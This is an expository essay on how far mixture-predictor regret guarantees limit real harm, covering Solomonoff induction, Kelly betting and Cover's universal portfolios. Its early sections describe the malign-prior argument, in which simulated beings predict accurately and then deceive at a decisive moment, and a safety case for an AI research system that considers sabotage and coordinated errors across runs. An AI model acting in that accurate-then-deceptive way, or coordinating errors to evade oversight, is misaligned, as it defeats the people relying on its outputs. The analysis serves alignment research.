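A mixture predictor can keep making errors on a simple pattern when the pattern is surrounded by other data. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) compares two cases. In the first, every symbol is 0, and the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to the zeros continuing for ever approaches 1. In the second, every second symbol is 0 and the symbols in between are arbitrary. For some choices of those symbols, the probabilities that the mixture gives to a 1 in the zero positions add up to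 infinity. The regret bound still holds against a component that predicts the zeros and treats the other symbols as fair coin tosses, because the mixture's gains on the other symbols offset its losses on the zeros. Those gains don't help an agent whose decisions depend only on the zeros.

### The malign-prior argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that Solomonoff's mixture may favour hypotheses that turn false at a decisive moment. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives a full account of the argument, which has four steps.

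1. Solomonoff's weights depend on the length of a program and not on how long it runs. A short program can therefore simulate an entire universe, together with a rule for reading data out of it.
2. Some simple universes would produce intelligent beings with goals. Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to a few fixed rules. He guesses that the rules, a suitable starting pattern and a read-out rule might take about 16 bytes, within a range of 10 to 1,000.
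3. Those beings could work out that people elsewhere use a mixture in which their universe is one of the hypotheses. By controlling the cells that the rule reads, they could output accurate predictions of someone else's data and so gain weight.
4. When an important decision depends on the mixture, they could output a false prediction that leads to the action they want.

The argument requires this roundabout hypothesis to be about as short as the honest one. An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and where in it the data come from, such as one particular person's keyboard. Xu thinks specifying the location may take a great many bits. The simulated beings could save some of them, because they would care only about places where someone is using such a mixture to make an important decision. He guesses they could ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes,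 and all but one in a thousand decisions. That would give the roundabout hypothesis an advantage of 30 to 40 bits, or a factor of a billion to a trillion in weight.

A program with a written-in date for switching from accurate to false predictions is more complicated than one that is simply accurate. But Xu argues that the simulated beings need no such instruction, since they would decide for themselves to be accurate first and deceptive later. The change of behaviour would follow from the same short program that produced them.

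Other replies question whether the beings could or would do it. Simulating other universes in enough detail would take resources they could use for their own goals. Different civilisations might push in opposite directions and cancel each other out. Nothing inside a simulated world reveals how its data are read out, so its inhabitants would have to guess which cells to control. Xu answers some of these points. For example, a civilisation could use many read-out channels at once, and a hundred rivals could each accept a 1% chance of influence instead of blocking one another.

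Researchers also disagree about whether the problem is specific to Solomonoff's mixture. Xu suggests that it may not matter in practice because no machine can compute the mixture, and that penalising slow programs might reduce it. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Xu's essay, argues that any powerful reasoner is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations and its hypotheses are about its own observations. Such a reasoner needs to explain why it sees the world from one particular place, and a simulator interested in that place is a simple explanation. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, likewise holds that the details of Solomonoff induction matter little and that a more general argument can replace them.

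Wyeth (*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, 2025) was sceptical at first. He had reasoned that if a sound method of inference gives serious weight to the possibility that it is running in a simulation, then we should too, and there is no attack. He changed his mind partly because Solomonoff's mixture has no built-in assumption that it is computed by something inside the world it predicts. We know that any predictor is part of its world, but the mixture needs extra bits to encode that fact, which gives an opening to a hypothesis that encodes it in fewer bits.

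Wyeth still doubts that the argument succeeds. The other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power and contain beings who care strongly about influencing other universes. Each important moment that passes without interference is also evidence against the hypothesis, though he expects this evidence to build up slowly, perhaps over many years. He guesses that the mixture "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

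In the discussion beneath Wyeth's essay, one commenter argued that a version of the mixture restricted to short, fast programs would be safe because its total prediction error has a known limit. Another replied that a hypothesis with its own goals can stay well within that limit and choose when to make its errors. The bound does allow this. Whether such hypotheses have enough weight to matter depends on the lengths of programs, and Xu's figures are guesses.

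### Low stakes as a remedy

If a few errors are unavoidable, the guarantee may still be useful where they do little harm. Christiano proposes this condition in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters.

His formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the largest difference in expected utility that a single decision can make, assuming that the system behaves as intended ever after. The second, k, is the latency: the number of steps before developers can use the data from one decision to retrain the system. The goal is for the system's total utility over T steps to be within

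O(ρk√T)

of the total for a system that always behaves as intended, where O means "up to a constant factor". Christiano adds that this is worth having only if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

The definition of ρ includes the long-run effects of a decision. If one action can permanently close off valuable options, ρ is very large and the situation is not low-stakes. Including these effects also lets us write the total regret as a sum with one term per decision. Christiano argues that training on each decision as it arises can keep this sum small. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, has regret of order √T when the loss function is convex, or bowl-shaped. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, so he relies on informal reasons to expect a similar result for them.

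The condition does restore a harm guarantee for a mixture predictor. Suppose the truth is deterministic and one of the components, and the agent makes a binary choice by following the mixture's more probable forecast. With a latency of k steps it makes at most k · log₂(1/w) errors, since up to k of them can occur before the first one affects the weights. No error costs more than ρ, so

total harm ≤ ρk · log₂(1/w).

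This limit is small only if the total harm from all the errors in the budget is tolerable, not just the harm from one. For a truth with a 10,000-bit program and no delay, the limit is 10,000ρ. The condition fails if the stakes keep growing, because no fixed ρ covers them.

In the railway example, the agent would still run the train if the stakes were low, but the company could afford the landslide. A company with billions in reserve can absorb an expected loss of 99,000, which is less than one cent a day when spread over 10 million days. The first landslide would bankrupt a company worth 50,000. Latency adds to the loss. If the agent needs a month to take the landslide into account, it runs the train for another 30 days, at an expected cost of nearly 3,000.

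Christiano also points out that low-stakes decisions can do great harm in total. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. An AI system could still make such a world much worse if people did not understand what each step was doing. The regret argument depends on an objective that measures harm correctly. Without one, retraining would not correct the steps.

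Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the condition to an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, runs for perhaps 12 hours and returns a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. A training process in which AI systems debate each other's answers is supposed to keep the share of wrong actions below a small rate ε′. The regret then becomes

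O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The second term grows linearly with time because retraining cannot remove errors that the training signal misses. If we ignore constants and set ε′ to 1%, this term is 10,000ρ after a million steps with no delay, ten times the first term.

To argue that the remaining errors are tolerable, Buhl and colleagues estimate how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research and how likely the system is to take that many in one run. With 1,000 actions and an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of five or more errors is about 0.4% if errors are independent. But errors from a hypothesis that predicts bad actions only at a particular moment would come together, and the average error rate gives little information about how likely that is. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as it can, but they concede that the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate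 and that the low-stakes condition probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

When one error can be catastrophic, regret of order √T is too weak a standard. Over 10,000 steps it allows a loss of 100ρ, equivalent to 100 catastrophes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead requires the total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as the planned number of steps increases. An agent that has to experience a landslide before it believes one can happen cannot meet that standard.

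## Kelly betting: log loss counted as money

Christiano's low-stakes condition puts a fixed limit on the harm from each error, and these harms add together. When a gambler reinvests winnings, each bet instead multiplies the gambler's wealth by some factor. Every extra nat of log loss divides final wealth by e, or about 2.72. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found this connection while looking for a practical meaning for the rate at which a communication channel carries information. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagines a gambler who receives tips over a noisy wire and can still bet at the original odds.

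### The horse race

Suppose that before each race a gambler divides the whole bankroll among the horses, with a fraction b(a) on horse a. A winning dollar pays back o(a) dollars, including the dollar itself. If horse a wins, the bankroll changes by the factor b(a) · o(a). Taking logarithms over many races gives

ln(final wealth / starting wealth) = Σ ln o(xₜ) + Σ ln b(xₜ), summed over the winners x₁, x₂, and so on.

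The first sum depends only on the odds and the results. If the gambler bets in proportion to a predictor's probabilities, the second sum is minus that predictor's total log loss, so

log wealth = constant − log loss.

Proportional betting also makes wealth grow fastest. When μ gives the true chances and the gambler bets according to q, the expected gain in log wealth per race is

Σ μ(a) · ln( μ(a) · o(a) ) − KL(μ‖q), summed over the horses.

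Only the last term depends on the bets, and it is zero when q equals μ. A gambler with the right probabilities can therefore ignore the posted odds, as Kelly remarks. Kelly considered only independent outcomes. *Information Theory* (Tune, 2013), a set of lecture slides, extends the rule to races whose results depend on earlier ones. The gambler then bets according to the conditional probabilities given the results so far, which a sequence predictor supplies.

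The formula assumes that the track keeps no share of the money, so that the values of 1/o(a) add up to 1. Betting in proportion to those values returns exactly the stake whichever horse wins, which amounts to holding cash. If the track takes a cut, the best policy keeps some cash out of the race, and log wealth no longer equals a constant minus log loss. The formula also assumes that the track pays the odds the gambler sees when betting. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes a computerised system that bet at 80 North American racetracks and lost about 7% before rebates, mainly because about half the money entered the pools at the last minute and shifted the odds.

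### What the regret bound is worth in money

Now compare two gamblers with the same starting wealth, one betting by the mixture ξ and the other by a component ν. The constant is the same for both, so it cancels:

mixture gambler's wealth / component gambler's wealth = ξ(x) / ν(x) ≥ w(ν).

A log-loss regret of at most ln(1/w) means that the mixture gambler always has at least a fraction w of the wealth the component would have earned. This is because betting with the mixture is equivalent to giving each component ν a share w(ν) of the starting bankroll and letting it bet only its own money, with no transfers between components. Each component's share of the total money at any time is its posterior weight.

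Log wealth has no lower limit, so this decision problem falls outside Hutter's loss bound. But if an agent's loss is minus the logarithm of its wealth, its decision regret equals its log-loss regret, so no conversion between them is needed.

In money, however, the guarantee can be tiny. A hypothesis that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If that hypothesis would have earned a trillion dollars, the guarantee is worth less than a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. The guarantee becomes useful only after the hypothesis's wealth has grown enough to offset its small weight. If the hypothesis picks every winner at even odds, its wealth doubles each race, so the guarantee reaches the starting bankroll after 100 races. If its log wealth grows by 0.020 nats a race, this takes about 3,440 races.

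### Ruin

A gambler may become unable to bet before those races are over. Suppose two horses race at even odds, and a 100-bit program computes every winner. The rest of the mixture's weight is on a rival predictor that gives each actual winner a probability of only 0.1. The gambler starts with $1,000 and loses 80% of it in every early race, which leaves $200, $40, $8, $1.60 and then 32 cents. If the smallest bet is $1, the gambler can no longer bet after five races.

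With infinitely divisible money, the same gambler would recover. Each race multiplies the odds in favour of the true program by 10, so the true program outweighs its rival after about 30 races, when the bankroll is around 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ dollars. The bankroll then doubles in almost every race, returning to $1,000 by race 100 and passing $1 million by race 110, as the regret bound implies. In both cases, the predictor's forecasts are nearly perfect after 35 races and its regret stays below 100 bits, but the ruined gambler has nothing left to bet.

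Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, acknowledges that a minimum bet always makes ruin possible, but says the chance is negligible if the minimum is small compared with the bankroll. Thorp, the mathematician who first used Kelly's rule at blackjack, assumes a player who knows the probabilities and has a real advantage. The gambler in the example has a bankroll 1,000 times the minimum but uses a predictor that starts out badly wrong.

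Changing the prior can limit the gambler's losses here. Suppose the gambler gives half the prior weight to a component whose probabilities match the odds, in this case a fair coin. That component's bets always return their stake, so by dominance a gambler who starts with $1,000 never has less than $500. In exchange, the gambler gives up at most half the wealth that the original mixture would have earned. Solomonoff's mixture already contains the fair coin, but if its program takes 10 bits, the guaranteed minimum is 98 cents. The remedy also requires a safe option, here cash, that the gambler can choose at any time.

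### Bad stakes and bad forecasts

A simple bet shows the difference between harm from a bad forecast and harm from using a good one badly. A gambler can repeatedly bet any fraction of the bankroll at even money and wins each bet with probability 0.6.

First, suppose the gambler knows this probability exactly, so the log-loss regret is zero, and wants to maximise expected wealth. Every dollar staked earns 20 cents on average, so the gambler stakes everything in every round. After 20 rounds, expected wealth is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times the starting amount. But the probability of winning all 20 rounds, and ending with about a million times the starting amount, is only 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. Otherwise the gambler loses everything, and better predictions can't prevent this because the predictions are already perfect.

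Kelly's rule treats the bet as a race between winning and losing. It puts 60% of the bankroll on one and 40% on the other, and after the opposing bets cancel, the net stake is 20%. Wealth then grows by

0.6 · ln 1.2 + 0.4 · ln 0.8 = 0.020 nats a round,

which doubles it about every 34 rounds.

A gambler who follows the same rule but believes the probability is 0.7 stakes 40%, twice as much. Growth becomes 0.6 · ln 1.4 + 0.4 · ln 0.6, or −0.0024 nats a round. This is 0.0226 nats below the best growth rate, a gap exactly equal to KL(0.6‖0.7). After 1,000 rounds, a typical gambler with the correct forecast has about 560 million times their starting wealth, while a typical gambler with the wrong forecast has lost 91% of theirs.

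A mixture limits the second kind of harm. If the 0.6 hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1000, the total expected loss of growth is at most 6.9 nats over all rounds. The gambler who keeps believing in 0.7 loses that much every 306 rounds.

| Stake | Win probability that would justify it under Kelly's rule | Expected wealth after 20 rounds (start = 1) | Median wealth after 20 rounds | Growth per round (nats) | Chance of ever losing half |
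|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 1.49 | 1.35 | 0.015 | 9–12% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.19 | 1.50 | 0.020 | 40–50% |
| 40% | 0.70 | 4.66 | 0.95 | −0.002 | 100% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 38.3 | 0 | −∞ | 100% |

Throughout the table, expected wealth rises with the stake, but median wealth falls once the stake exceeds the Kelly stake. Above a stake of about 39%, growth is negative and wealth tends to zero with probability 1.

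### Half Kelly

Even a bettor who follows Kelly's rule with perfect forecasts is likely to suffer large losses along the way. Thorp treats wealth as moving continuously and finds that the chance of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting amount is x, so a Kelly bettor has a 1/2 chance of losing half the bankroll at some point. A bettor who stakes half as much has a chance of x³, or 1/8 for losing half, and still gets three-quarters of the maximum growth rate. The chances are slightly lower in the 0.6 bet, as the table shows, because wealth moves in jumps. Thorp reports that most of the gamblers and investors he knows prefer half Kelly or something close to it.

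Half Kelly also protects against overconfidence. In the 0.6 bet, it equals the full Kelly stake for someone who averages a forecast of 0.6 with the 0.5 implied by the odds. If a half-Kelly bettor believes the probability is 0.7 when it is 0.6, they stake 20%, which is the best stake for growth. Thorp expects bettors to err toward overconfidence because investors often find strategies by searching past data, which tends to inflate the estimated advantage, and because successful strategies attract competitors who reduce the advantage. Betting twice the correct Kelly stake brings growth to about zero, with increasingly large swings. Thorp observes that bettors who do this usually quit during a deep fall or can no longer meet the minimum bet.

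Stricter criteria lead to smaller stakes. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides average log growth by its standard deviation, and by this measure the best stake in the 0.6 bet is zero.

### Samuelson's objections

Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms of wealth add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and not because of how gamblers value money. In a game that never ends, his bettor eventually gets ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead. But if the betting stops after a fixed number of rounds, he wrote, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke or having a fortune.

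The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that this is no reason for everyone to bet that way. In letters to William Ziemba, he described three investors who divide their money between cash and a stock. In each period, the stock is equally likely to quadruple or fall to a quarter of its value. Tom values wealth W at √W, Dick at ln W and Harriet at −1/W. To maximise expected utility, Tom puts everything into the stock, Dick half and Harriet two-ninths.

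Dick follows Kelly's rule, and the probability that he ends up richer than either of the others tends to 1. Samuelson conceded this in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979) but denied that Harriet should copy Dick. Dick's portfolio multiplies wealth by 2.5 or 0.625, so the average of 1/W after one period is 1, and Harriet values it no more than cash. She values her own portfolio as much as a certain gain of 11% after one period and 187% after ten, while Dick's is still worth no more to her than cash.

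Samuelson also objected that no period, however long, guarantees a good result. Ziemba agrees, and illustrates this with a simulation of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. In 1,000 runs from a starting wealth of 1,000, full Kelly had a median final wealth of 17,269 and ended above 100,000 in 166 of them. Its worst result was 18, a loss of more than 98%. Half Kelly had a median of 8,043 and a worst result of 145. A later version of the simulation also tested quarter Kelly, which never finished below 513 but rarely reached 10,000.

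Ziemba's general reply is that Samuelson's points are correct but do not count against the method's uses. He maintains that the rule's supporters never claimed it maximises other people's utility. The collection on Kelly investing that he edited with Leonard MacLean and Thorp reprints Samuelson's papers beside the work they criticise. For those who want more security, Ziemba recommends betting only a fraction of the Kelly stake. Samuelson's letters suggested that half Kelly, or Harriet's −1/W, describes real investors better. Half Kelly and −1/W give the same stake when returns are lognormal. So Samuelson and Ziemba disagree more about what the long-run theorem justifies than about how much a cautious person should bet.

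Kelly betting's long-run advantage can also take a very large number of bets to appear. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* shows this for risky ventures, although a moderate number of plays is enough in low-risk cases. Thorp discusses the same complaint from John Leib, a blackjack writer. With a win probability of 0.51, a Kelly bettor has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of a half-Kelly bettor after 10,000 rounds. Thorp answers that a slow advantage is still worth having. If one game gives an advantage of 1.1% and another 1.0%, it takes two million equal bets before the better game has an 84% chance of being ahead, but a sensible player would still care which game to play.

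Robert Merton and Samuelson raised a more technical objection in 1974. They argued that expected utility does not reduce to a criterion based only on the mean and variance of log wealth, even over a long horizon, where log wealth is the sum of many small changes. In the 0.6 bet, for example, a typical Kelly bettor has about 6 × 10⁸ times the starting wealth after 1,000 rounds, but the average is around 10¹⁷ times, because a few extraordinarily lucky runs dominate it. An investor who cares about those runs, or about equally rare bad ones, cannot judge the bet by its typical outcome.

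Ziemba answers with results from David Luenberger and Harry Markowitz. Luenberger defines preferences over whole infinite sequences of wealth, and under some natural assumptions these preferences reduce to comparing expected log growth. Markowitz considers it fair to say that one portfolio does better in the long run if, with probability 1, it eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. But he accepts Samuelson's conclusion for anyone whose utility depends on final wealth. Kelly's rule becomes optimal in the limit if utility depends on the growth rate achieved. The dispute is therefore about what the investor values, which can't be settled by the theorem about log wealth.

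*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) studies a family of utility functions that includes those of Tom, Dick and Harriet. It shows that, over a long horizon, each investor acts like a Kelly bettor with a distorted forecast. In the 0.6 bet, Tom would stake 38%, as if the win probability were 0.69, and Harriet 10%, as if it were 0.55, though both know it is 0.6. Someone who saw only Tom's stakes could not easily tell whether he liked risk or had too optimistic a forecast.

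The distortion comes from unlikely outcomes that matter greatly to the investor. Tom's choice depends on runs with unusually many wins and Harriet's on runs with unusually many losses, and both kinds of run become rarer as the horizon grows. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether decisions should depend on such runs.

How much harm the regret bound allows a mixture gambler depends on the gambler's utility function. Suppose the best component has a prior weight of 1/1000. Dick, whose utility is log W, can lose at most 6.9 units of utility relative to that component, whatever its wealth. Harriet, whose utility is −1/W, can end up with an outcome 1,000 times as bad as the component's, because 1/W can be 1,000 times as large.

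### Averages over time and averages over gamblers

The physicist Ole Peters defends growth maximisation without appealing to anyone's preferences. When a gambler stakes everything on the 0.6 bet each round, expected wealth grows by 20% a round. This is the average over a very large number of gamblers playing in parallel, but a single gambler who keeps playing this way is almost certain to go broke. Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average over many parallel copies equals its average over time in one copy. Wealth in repeated betting is not ergodic, but its growth rate is, as long as the gambler stakes a fixed fraction below 100%.

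In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters uses this distinction to reinterpret Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century proposal that people maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Bernoulli presented the logarithm as a description of how people value money, but Peters argues that he had unknowingly replaced an average over gamblers with an average over time. Peters also thinks freely chosen utility functions are too arbitrary, because people can use them to justify reckless behaviour. The best long-run policy also depends on whether the gambler reinvests winnings. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. His winnings then add up instead of multiplying, so he does best by maximising expected money.

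*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* tests whether people respond to this difference. Participants' wealth changed by addition in one condition and by multiplication in the other. They chose approximately as if they had linear utility under additive changes and logarithmic utility under multiplicative ones, as Peters's theory predicts.

In 2020 Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang defended expected utility theory, arguing that it makes no assumption about ergodicity because in its basic form it covers a single choice, not how wealth changes over time. They also thought Peters gave too little weight to individual preferences. Their counterexample is a one-off choice between a certain large loss and an almost certain gain with a negligible chance of an even larger loss. Growth maximisation can favour the certain loss. For instance, if the larger loss is everything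 one owns, the gamble's expected log wealth is minus infinity, however small the probability of that loss. They criticised the experiment too, because its two conditions also differed in how ambiguous the gambles were and how hard the probabilities were to calculate.

Peters explains well why expected wealth misleads a gambler who reinvests over many rounds. But his argument doesn't show that someone who faces a single decision, or who will retire on a fixed date, should maximise growth. Samuelson's Harriet can accept every statement about time averages and still prefer her own portfolio. Maximising growth also doesn't by itself keep the risk of a deep fall low. Even with perfect forecasts, a Kelly bettor has about a 50% chance of losing half their starting money at some point.

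### Risk-constrained Kelly

A gambler can instead limit the chance of a deep fall directly. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, maximise expected log growth subject to a limit on drawdown, the largest fall below starting wealth. The gambler chooses a level α and a probability β, and wants the chance of wealth ever dropping below α times its starting value to be less than β. That condition is hard to optimise directly, so they replace it with a stricter one. If R is the factor by which a round changes wealth, the stake must satisfy

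E[R^(−λ)] ≤ 1, where λ = ln β / ln α.

To see why this works, follow the quantity W^(−λ), where W is current wealth as a multiple of starting wealth. It begins at 1, and the condition prevents its expected value from rising in any round. When wealth first falls below α, the quantity exceeds α^(−λ), which equals 1/β. If such a fall had a probability of β or more, the expected value would be above 1, which is impossible. Hence

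probability that wealth ever falls below α < α^λ = β.

The full Kelly stake in the 0.6 bet satisfies the condition with λ = 1, since 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. The chance of ever losing more than half is therefore below 1/2, in line with Thorp's approximation. A gambler who wants less than a 10% chance of ever losing more than 30% needs a λ of about 6.46, which reduces the stake to 5.4%. Growth falls to 0.0094 nats a round, a little less than half of Kelly's. The same λ bounds the chance of a loss of any size, so this stake also keeps the chance of ever losing more than half below 1.2%.

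Busseti and colleagues tested the method on a problem with 19 risky bets, cash and 100 possible outcomes, simulating 100 rounds 10,000 times. Full Kelly lost more than 30% at some point in about 40% of the runs. With the 10% limit on this risk, 7.3% of runs did, and growth fell from 0.062 to 0.043 nats a round. When they adjusted λ until the simulated risk was about 10%, growth was 0.047, compared with about 0.035 for a fractional Kelly bet with the same risk. In their second example, which used a continuous range of returns, fractional Kelly did essentially as well as the method. For a bet with only two outcomes, the method always gives either the full Kelly stake or a fraction of it.

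The guarantee requires that cash be available and keep its value, and that returns be independent and identically distributed across rounds. The gambler must also know that distribution or at least be able to draw samples from it. The expected value in the constraint uses the true probabilities, so if the gambler computes it from a forecast, the guarantee is only as reliable as the forecast.

For example, suppose the true win probability is still 0.6, but a gambler believes it is 0.7. With the same 10% limit, the gambler stakes 11.2%. The chance of ever losing more than 30% is then between 29% and 40%, although the gambler calculates that it is below 10%.

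## Universal portfolios and what their guarantee leaves out

A Kelly gambler needs a forecast for every race, but an investor choosing among stocks may not have a forecast worth trusting, or even a list of hypotheses about the market. Thomas Cover's *Universal Portfolios* (1991) showed that such an investor can still use a mixture by averaging over investment strategies instead of forecasts.

### Gains from two assets that go nowhere

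A constantly rebalanced portfolio divides wealth among assets in the same fixed proportions at the start of every period. An investor who holds half stock and half cash, for example, sells some stock after its price rises and buys some after it falls. Keeping everything in one asset is a special case.

Rebalancing can make money even when no asset gains value in the long run. Blum and Kalai (1999), in *Universal Portfolios With and Without Transaction Costs*, give the example of cash and a stock whose price alternately halves and doubles. A portfolio rebalanced every period to hold half its value in each is multiplied by 3/4 in one period and by 3/2 in the next, so it grows by a factor of 9/8 every two periods. After 100 periods, $1 has become $361. The gain depends on the price recovering. If the stock only ever halved, the same portfolio would lose a quarter of its value each period.

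The best proportions become clear only afterwards. Cover's universal portfolio therefore spreads the starting money evenly over every possible set of proportions, just as the mixture gambler divides a bankroll among components. If Sₙ(b) is the factor by which portfolio b multiplies its money over n periods, then

universal wealth = average of Sₙ(b) over all portfolios b.

The investor needs only one account and rebalances it at the start of each period to the average of all the proportions, weighted by the wealth each would have earned so far.

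In the example, a portfolio with a share s in the stock grows by a factor of 1 + s(1 − s)/2 every two periods. Starting from $1, the average wealth over all s is $2.34 after 20 periods, compared with $3.25 for the best rebalanced portfolio. After 100 periods, the average is $135 and the best portfolio has $361.

### The guarantee

There are infinitely many portfolios here, so each one starts with a share of zero and dominance gives no useful bound. Blum and Kalai's proof uses the portfolios close to the best one instead.

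Let b\* be the rebalanced portfolio that turns out best in hindsight, and S\* its final wealth. For any other portfolio b, find the smallest α for which b puts at least 1 − α times as much into every asset as b\* does. A fraction 1 − α of b's money is then invested exactly like b\*, so in each period b grows by at least 1 − α times the factor for b\*. Over n periods,

Sₙ(b) ≥ (1 − α)ⁿ · S\*.

With m assets, the portfolios for which α is at most some value a form a copy of the whole set, shrunk by a in each of its m − 1 dimensions. They make up a fraction a^(m−1) of all portfolios. Averaging over the whole set gives

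universal wealth / S\* ≥ ∫ (1 − α)ⁿ · (m − 1)α^(m−2) dα = 1 / C(n+m−1, m−1), with α running from 0 to 1,

where C(n+m−1, m−1) is the number of ways to choose m − 1 items from n + m − 1. This number is never more than (n+1)^(m−1). The investor's regret in log wealth is therefore at most (m − 1) · ln(n + 1). This limit grows slowly with time instead of staying constant.

*Universal Portfolios with Side Information* (Cover and Ordentlich, 1996) had given a longer proof of the same bound, along with a tighter bound. If the investor uses a Dirichlet(1/2) distribution, which gives more of the starting money to portfolios that concentrate on a few assets, the factor falls to 2(n+1)^((m−1)/2), roughly the square root of the original. *The Cost of Achieving the Best Portfolio in Hindsight* (Ordentlich and Cover, 1997) gives the smallest factor that any strategy can guarantee. The table lists each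 factor for 5,000 trading days, or about 20 years.

| Factor by which the investor may fall short of the best rebalanced portfolio | 2 assets | 10 assets |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, simple bound (n+1)^(m−1) | 5,001 | 2.0 × 10³³ |
| Even split, C(n+m−1, m−1) | 5,001 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Dirichlet(1/2) split, 2(n+1)^((m−1)/2) | 141 | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Smallest factor any strategy can guarantee | 89 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |

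Cover proved that the universal portfolio's shortfall per period tends to zero, so it has the same long-run growth rate as the best rebalanced portfolio. With ten assets and an even split, the factor of 5.4 × 10²⁷ amounts to 1.3% a day over 5,000 days. But 1.3% a day compounds to a factor of 25 a year, and the best portfolio would have to grow that fast for 20 years before the bound guaranteed the investor even the original $1.

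### Why no strategy does much better

Ordentlich and Cover treat investing as a contest in which an opponent sees the investor's strategy and then chooses the prices. Suppose the investor starts with $1, and in each period one of two assets keeps its value and the other becomes worthless. However the investor splits the money in a period, the amounts left under the two outcomes add up to the amount held before. The strategy's final wealth, summed over all 2ⁿ possible sequences of n periods, is therefore exactly $1. The final wealth of the best rebalanced portfolio for each sequence, summed the same way, is about $89 for 5,000 periods. So on at least one sequence, the strategy ends with at most about 1/89 of the best portfolio's wealth.

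More obvious strategies can do much worse. An investor who puts half the money in each of two assets and never trades can go broke in two periods. In the first period, the first asset becomes worthless and the second doubles. In the second period, the second asset becomes worthless and the first doubles, but the investor has nothing left in the first. Rebalancing to half and half would have preserved all the money, and the universal portfolio with an even split keeps two-thirds of it. An investor who always copies the best portfolio so far can also lose everything in two periods.

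This is a strong defence of Cover's method. The method assumes no model of the market, and Cover explicitly allows for crashes like those of 1929 and 1987. *Cover's universal portfolio, stochastic portfolio theory and the numeraire portfolio* (2016) concludes that hindsight gives no significant advantage in long-run growth. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (Agrawal and Ramdas, 2026) confirms for a related betting problem that logarithmic regret is the best possible against adversarial data. It also constructs a mixture whose regret eventually grows only like the logarithm of a logarithm if the bets are fair.

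But the defence covers only one benchmark. Cover acknowledges that the case for his method rests almost entirely on accepting the best rebalanced portfolio as the goal, a goal open to the same objection Samuelson raised against log utility. Fixed proportions give the highest growth rate when returns are independent draws from one distribution, but they cannot exploit patterns over time. In the halving and doubling example, an investor who noticed the alternation could double the money every two periods and have $1,024 after 20. Cover and Ordentlich show how to use a signal by running a separate universal portfolio for each of its values. If the signal shows which move comes next, their bound guarantees at least $23 after 20 periods, ten times what the ordinary universal portfolio earns.

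Regret is larger against stronger benchmarks. *Universal Dynamic Portfolios* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the investor with portfolios whose proportions may change over time. If P is the total amount of change, the worst-case regret is at least of order √(mnP) over most of the range, instead of m · ln n. The paper's algorithm comes close to this limit. When the benchmark changes its proportions only S times, the algorithm's regret is of order m(1 + S) · ln(mn), so each change adds about as much regret as starting again.

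### Tests on stock prices

Cover tested the universal portfolio on pairs of stocks from the New York Stock Exchange over the 22 years ending in 1985, with daily rebalancing and no trading costs. The table shows the factor by which each investment grew.

| Assets | Each asset held alone | Best rebalanced portfolio | Universal portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iroquois Brands, Kin Ark | 8.9, 4.1 | 73.6 | 38.7 |
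| Commercial Metals, Mei Corp. | 52.0, 22.9 | 103.0 | 72.6 |
| Commercial Metals and Kin Ark, each with and without borrowed money | 52.0, 4.1 without; 19.7, 0.0 with | 262.4 | 98.4 |

In the last row, adding the two borrowing options raised the universal portfolio's result from 78.5 to 98.4, even though an investor who bought only Kin Ark with 50% borrowed money would have lost almost everything. A disastrous portfolio could lose only the share of the money placed in it.

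Cover picked Iroquois and Kin Ark because they were volatile, which favours rebalancing. With IBM and Coca-Cola, which moved closely together, the universal portfolio barely beat the two stocks. The results are also a poor guide to the worst-case bound. For each pair, Cover approximated the full set of portfolios with 21 portfolios, whose weights varied in steps of 5%. With Iroquois and Kin Ark, dominance guaranteed only 1/21 of the best result on this grid, or growth by a factor of 3.5. The actual factor was 38.7 because many portfolios near the best one also did well.

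Strategies with weaker guarantees have sometimes earned more. *On-Line Portfolio Selection Using Multiplicative Updates* (Helmbold, Schapire and colleagues, 1998) describes an algorithm that adjusts the proportions by a multiplicative rule and earned more than Cover's universal portfolio on 22 years of New York data. The algorithm's worst-case regret is of order √n, and even that bound requires a limit on how extreme the returns can be. *Adaptive Universal Portfolios* (O'Sullivan and Edelman, 2013) found the universal portfolio weak in practice and proposed an alternative with faster early growth.

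### Trading costs

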